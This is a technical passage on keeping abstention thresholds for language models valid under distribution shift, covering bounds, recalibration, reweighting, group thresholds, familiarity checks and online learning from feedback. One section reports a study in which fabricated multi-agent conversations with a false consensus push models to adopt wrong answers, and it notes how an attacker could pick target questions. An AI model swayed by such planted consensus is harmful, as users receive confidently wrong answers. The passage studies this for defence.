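Thresholds from one dataset usually broke their limits on another in Balaji's and Kotte's tests. How far a guarantee can slip depends on how different the two kinds of data are. Total variation distance (TV) measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the new data lie at distance TV from the calibration data, no probability can change by more than TV, so

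set coverage on new data ≥ 1 − α − TV

joint error on new data ≤ α + TV

selective error on new data ≤ R + TV/C

Here R is the selective error and C is the answer rate, both on familiar data. In the worst case, the change in the data replaces right answers above the threshold with wrong ones. Dividing by C expresses these extra errors as a share of the answers given.

Suppose easy, medium and hard questions each make up a third of the calibration data, but 17%, 33% and 50% of the questions in use. If nothing changes within the groups, TV is about 0.17, the increase in the share of hard questions. Salem and colleagues made this change with Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, where selective error had been 7% at an answer rate of 85%. The bound limits selective error after the change to 7% + 17%/0.85, or 27%. It rose to only about 10%, because the model abstained on some of the hard questions and answered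 others correctly.

Two whole datasets are often so easy to tell apart that the total variation (TV) distance between them is close to 1 and the bound is useless. An operator can get a tighter bound by comparing only the score and whether the answer is right, since the guarantee depends only on these. This distance is never larger than the one between the whole datasets, but measuring it requires labelled answers from the new data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) proved a more general bound on how much coverage prediction sets lose in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*.

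### Calibrating again

An operator who has labels from the new data can recalibrate the threshold. Salem and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge with a 10% limit on selective error. With the old threshold, the model answered 29% of the new questions. When they calibrated the threshold only on new questions, it answered none with 25 labels, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Adding the old calibration questions to the 500 new ones reduced the answer rate to 42%. But when they moved models from NQ Open to TriviaQA, even 500 new labels produced no usable threshold.

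*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* reports similar gains with a limit on joint error, the share of all problems that the model answers wrongly. Without abstention, a Qwen3-8B model trained on other maths problems gave wrong answers to 30.3% of the problems in Omni-MATH, a harder set. Calibrating on Omni-MATH problems reduced this to 5.8%, within the target of 6.5%. The model then answered only about 22% of the problems, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong.

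Four other methods are meant for operators who don't have such labels or whose data keep changing:

| Method | What must hold instead of exchangeability | Labels from the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the calibration questions | Only the mix of questions changes, and the operator can estimate how | None |
| Set a threshold for each group | Questions within each group stay the same | None |
| Use a stricter threshold on unfamiliar inputs | The new data are no riskier than the data used to set that threshold | None |
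| Learn the threshold from feedback | The feedback is correct | A verdict on every answer given |

### Reweighting the calibration questions

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) extended conformal prediction to covariate shift, where the mix of questions changes but the chance of a right answer to any given question does not. Each calibration question x gets a weight equal to the density ratio

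w(x) = (probability of x in the new data) / (probability of x in the calibration data)

A question that is twice as common in the new data therefore counts twice. Suppose half of 200 calibration questions are easy and half are hard, but 80% of new questions are hard. Easy questions get a weight of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and hard ones a weight of 1.6. If 60 easy and 40 hard answers pass a threshold, with two and six errors, the unweighted selective error is 8%. The weighted estimate is

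(2 × 0.4 + 6 × 1.6) / (60 × 0.4 + 40 × 1.6) = 10.4/88 ≈ 12%

Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. These 100 answers carry about as much information as 69 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula.

With two groups, an operator can estimate the ratios by counting. Counting doesn't work for hidden states, because they have thousands of entries and practically never repeat. The usual substitute is a classifier trained to tell new questions from calibration questions. If both samples are the same size and the classifier gives a question probability c of being new, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). This is 9 when c is 0.9 and 999 when c is 0.999, so a small error in c can make one calibration question outweigh hundreds of others. With so many entries, the classifier may separate the two samples completely. The calibration questions then all get weights near zero, so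 reweighting them is no longer useful.

An operator could avoid this by estimating the ratio from the probe's score alone, which is a single number. But the guarantee then holds only if answers with the same score are right equally often in both datasets, which is often untrue when the dataset changes.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, tackle the estimation problem by restricting how the mix may change. Before seeing the data, the operator divides the questions into cells, such as bands of the confidence score, and assumes that the density ratio is constant within each cell. The method estimates these ratios by counting calibration questions and unlabelled new ones. It then uses separate data to test a preset list of thresholds for two things:

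- Reweighted selective error must be below the limit, with a margin for mistakes in the estimated ratios.
- The answer rate on the new questions must be above a minimum chosen by the operator.

If no threshold passes both tests, the method certifies none. The minimum answer rate prevents the system from meeting its error limit by abstaining on nearly everything.

Some restriction like the cells is necessary. Liu and colleagues prove that knowing only an upper limit on the density ratio is not enough. For any valid procedure and any amount of data, there are cases where a good threshold exists but the procedure refuses at least half the time. Within any small region, the new data could consist mainly of questions the model gets wrong, and unlabelled questions can't show this. In a synthetic test where the mix changed inside the cells, the method certified thresholds that did not meet its guarantee.

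Estimating the ratios also takes a lot of data. The researchers tried 1,024 synthetic settings in which the assumptions held. A version given the true ratios certified thresholds in 583 of them, and the version that estimated the ratios in only eight. Neither exceeded its limits. In one setting, reliable certification took about 16,000 examples with known ratios and about a million with estimated ones, although other differences between the versions account for some of that gap. With a million examples, the method succeeded every time with four cells, 72% of the time with eight, and never with 16 or more. A division fine enough to describe hidden states would need far more than 16 cells.

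They also calibrated on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and applied the method to NewsQA, whose passages are news articles. The operator required at most 10% selective error and an answer rate of at least 60%. The method issued no threshold in any of the 2,000 trials, 1,000 for each of two models. Labels examined afterwards suggest this was right, since the highest answer rate compatible with 10% error was about 5% for Llama 3 8B and 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A simpler rule without safety margins issued a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of trials, and about 28% of the answers it let through were wrong.

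An operator could apply this method to a probe by using a few bands of the probe's score as the cells. The method doesn't need new labels, but the error rate within each band must stay the same.

### When other agents' answers cause the shift

Reweighting can't help if the questions stay the same and only the scores change. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated prediction sets on four open models answering multiple-choice questions without other agents. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. It rose to about 94% when the other agents were all correct or disagreed with one another.

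The models' scores had changed because the models tended to adopt the wrong answer. The distribution of questions was the same, so every density ratio was 1 and reweighting changed nothing. If the conversation were counted as part of the question, this would be a covariate shift, but an attacker who writes the conversation can change it at any time, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate.

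Coverage fell by more than the average, from 87% to 47%, on questions where the model's confidence was just high enough for the set to include the correct answer. An attacker could find similar questions without knowing any answers by choosing those on which the model was least confident.

Hu and Su also tested a system that acts only when the prediction set contains one answer. On questions where the other agents had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, it acted on the wrong answer in 12% of cases with a combination of the four models, and in 71% with the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The false consensus can therefore lead a system to act when it should abstain.

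Calibrating with the same misleading conversations restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% when the models were calibrated and tested alone. This method also requires the operator to know which questions an attacker will target.

Hu and Su report results only for scores based on output probabilities, though they mention the same collapse when models state their confidence in words. A probe could lose coverage too, because text from other agents also changes the hidden states, but the loss might be larger or smaller than for those scores.

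A new prompt can have a similar effect without an attacker. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, a threshold calibrated on the ordinary prompt gave a selective error of 20%, twice the limit. Recalibration lowered the error to 7% and the answer rate from 67% to 36%.

### Separate thresholds for groups

If hard questions become more common, a single threshold may accept too many wrong answers even if nothing changes within each difficulty group. Suppose that 2% of accepted answers to easy questions are wrong, along with 8% for medium questions and 18% for hard ones. If accepted answers are divided equally among the three groups, selective error is 9.3%. If the shares are 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard, it rises to 12%.

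Setting a separate threshold for each group can prevent this. Overall selective error is the average of the groups' selective errors, weighted by how many answers each group receives. If each group's error is at most 10%, the overall error is therefore at most 10% for any mix of groups. The guarantee then needs exchangeability only within each group, but the operator has to be able to tell which group a new question belongs to.

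Salem and colleagues tested this on ARC-Challenge. The difficulty groups were equal in size in the calibration data, but half of the test questions were hard. The table shows how often selective error exceeded the 10% limit. The first number in each cell is the result when difficulty was defined by the model's own confidence, and the second is the result when it was defined by another model's confidence.

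| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47%, 31% | 0%, 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32%, 36% | 0%, 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15%, 39% | 11%, 7% |

The second figure in each cell is the fairer test because the model's own confidence also determines which answers pass the threshold. By that figure, a single threshold broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

Their full method arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within a subject. It applies the threshold of the smallest group first. If the answer doesn't pass, or that group has no certified threshold, it moves to the next larger group, whose threshold is set using only the calibration questions still unanswered after the smaller groups' thresholds were applied. The method divides the failure probability δ among the groups so that the guarantee covers all of them at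 once.

Without shift, the full method reduced violations for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge from 11% of trials to none, but the answer rate fell from 85% to 48%. ARC-Challenge has only one subject, so the difficulty groups produced nearly all of this change. Selective error fell to 1.8%, far below the 10% limit, so the system withheld many answers it could safely have given. Dividing δ among the groups accounts for about 11 of the 37 points lost in answer rate. At a 10% limit, one group with δ = 0.05 needs at least 29 error-free answers for a certificate, but if δ is divided equally among five groups, each needs at least 44.

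Even without a shift, the violation rate is 11%, higher than the promised 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sets, but a binomial limit should hold for sets of any size. Chance variation in the test sets could explain part of the excess. Another likely cause is that the method searches 100 thresholds for each group and keeps the loosest one that passes. The proof doesn't account for this search, because it divides δ among groups but not among thresholds. Dong and Shinnou's certificate for agreement scores has the same gap.

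A linear probe did very poorly in these tests. With one threshold and no shift, Qwen3-4B answered 5% of questions when the confidence score came from the probe and 85% when it came from the probability of the chosen option. Salem and colleagues say that the probe's confidence estimates were poorly calibrated, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold depends on the order of the scores, not their values. The probe must have ranked too many wrong answers near the top. An operator with a better probe would still need enough calibration labels in every group to use group thresholds.

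### Why no method can guarantee every question

Smaller groups give more specific guarantees, but without further assumptions, a guarantee for each individual question would force the system to abstain on almost everything.

Suppose there are a million equally common questions and the operator labels 1,000 of them at random for calibration. Any particular question has a 99.9% chance of being missing from the calibration set. Compare two worlds that differ only in whether the model gets that question right. If the question is missing, the calibration data are the same in both worlds, so the system makes the same decision about whether to answer it.

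A guarantee for every question might require that, if the model gets a question wrong, the system answers it with probability at most 10%. The system can then answer the same question with probability at most 10.1% if the model gets it right. This limit applies to every question, so the overall answer rate can't exceed 10.1%, however accurate the model is. A system could do nearly as well by ignoring the data and answering 10% of questions at random.

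Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved a related impossibility result for prediction sets in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*. An operator can avoid these limits by assuming that similar questions have similar error rates, but the guarantee then depends on what counts as similar. A good probe may make this assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

### A stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs

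A system could also check whether each input looks familiar and be more cautious when it doesn't. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that choose from a fixed list of options. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead rejects unfamiliar instructions before its model translates them into formal logic.

Saeed and colleagues use hidden states to detect unfamiliar inputs but not to judge answers. They average the final layer's hidden states over the input text and measure the distance from that average to the nearest familiar examples. They compute the risk score with a logistic regression on output signals, including the highest option probability, its lead over the next option, the entropy of the probabilities, the number of options and the total probability of valid option labels. For the smaller model, the regression also uses whether the choice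 changes when the options are reordered.

Familiar inputs get a threshold certified on familiar data. To prepare for unfamiliar ones, the researchers also calibrated on two other datasets, one of science questions and one of messages labelled by emotion. An input farther away than 95% of the familiar examples gets the stricter of the two thresholds. An alarm that monitors the whole stream of inputs can also switch every input to the stricter threshold. The researchers state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

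The tests covered nine shifted datasets, with three training runs each. The table shows how many of the 27 tests exceeded a 10% limit on selective error, followed by the average answer rate.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, one threshold | 15, 43% | 5, 56% |
| Learned score from output uncertainty, one threshold | 5, 38% | 3, 56% |
| Full method with the familiarity check | 4, 33% | 6, 60% |
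| Full method's score, stricter threshold for every input | 3, 33% | 2, 53% |
| Answer when the conformal set has one option | 14, 54% | 9, 74% |

The learned score greatly helped the smaller model, but the familiarity check added almost nothing. The check can change a decision only when the threshold from the additional datasets is stricter than the familiar threshold, which was not the case in every run. Using the stricter threshold for every input led to the fewest violations, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after analysing the results. With a 5% limit, the full method had no violations because it answered almost nothing.

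Distance is also a poor predictor of whether an answer is right. A score based only on distance had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50 on the shifted data, and adding distance to the risk score increased the number of violations. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the model made confident mistakes on some that looked familiar.

An alarm based on hidden-state distance detected 97% to 98% of complete changes of subject, usually within about a dozen inputs. It almost never went off when some correct labels became much more common, because each input still resembled earlier ones. An alarm that counted predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of these changes in label frequency, after about 36 inputs.

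Detecting a change in the data doesn't make the stricter threshold safe. After a switch to MMLU, the smaller model's selective error exceeded 10% in 98% of simulated streams with a single threshold, and in 44% when the threshold was switched after an alarm. For the larger model, switching thresholds reduced the share of such streams only from 100% to 84%.

An operator could replace the risk score with a correctness probe and keep the same procedure. But probes often become much worse at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct when the data are unfamiliar, and a stricter threshold can't fix that. On two of the shifted datasets, even among the smaller model's most confident 5% of choices, 30% to 60% were wrong, so the system had to abstain on nearly everything to be safe.

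### Learning the threshold from feedback

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* presents ExAUL, a method that assumes nothing about how questions arrive. An adversary may choose each question after seeing the system's earlier decisions, though not its current threshold. The system's only feedback is whether each answer it gives is right, such as a user's thumbs up or down.

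ExAUL keeps a weight for each threshold on a fixed list, 1,000 of them in the experiments. For every question, it draws a threshold at random in proportion to the weights and answers if the score is high enough. It then calculates a loss:

- right answer: 0
- wrong answer: λ/(1 + λ)
- abstention: (1 + λα)/(1 + λ)

The constant λ is the square root of the planned number of questions, T. With α = 0.10 and λ = 100, the penalty is 0.99 for a wrong answer and about 0.11 for an abstention. Answering is therefore worthwhile when the chance of error is below about 11%, and this cut-off approaches α as λ grows.

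One verdict gives ExAUL information about many thresholds. Suppose an answer scores 0.7. If the system gives the answer, it would have done so with the same loss at any threshold up to 0.7. If it abstains, it would also have abstained at any threshold above 0.7. ExAUL updates all the thresholds in the relevant group and lowers the weights of those with large losses. It scales up losses that had a small chance of being observed, so that they still count enough.

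The guarantee comes from a limit on regret, the difference between the system's total loss and that of the best single threshold in hindsight. One threshold on the list is so high that it always leads to abstention. The system's total loss can't exceed that threshold's total by more than the regret. Writing out both totals and rearranging them gives

selective error ≤ α + 1/λ + (1 + 1/λ) × regret / (number of answers given)

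With high probability, ExAUL's regret grows no faster than the square root of T, apart from a factor that depends on the number of thresholds. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero if the system keeps answering a fixed share of questions.

The guaranteed error rate can take a long time to approach the target. With 1,000 thresholds, a 10% target and half of all questions answered, the published bound at 90% confidence allows a selective error of about 20% after 60,000 questions and about 12.4% after a million. Actual error can be lower. In a simulated conversation with GPT-5.4 and a 10% target, selective error was about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention.

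The bound applies to the average error rate over the whole history, so good periods can offset bad ones. If 5% of the first 50,000 answers are wrong and 35% of the next 10,000, the total is 6,000 errors in 60,000 answers, or 10%, but a user who arrives during the second period should expect 35%. The same averaging hides differences between kinds of questions. When *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* mixed TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions at a 10% target, selective error was 5% to 7% on TriviaQA and 16% to 21% on Natural Questions.

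ExAUL needs a correct verdict on every answer given, which real users rarely provide. In the main experiments, a smaller GPT model supplied the verdicts, which matched human judgements on about 92% of a sample of answers.

The experiments used answer probabilities and agreement among five samples, but the proof allows any score between 0 and 1, including a probe's. The score may change during use, so an operator could retrain the probe on accumulated feedback without restarting the guarantee. When the researchers replaced the score with random noise half the time, selective error still moved towards the target but took longer to reach it, and the system abstained more.
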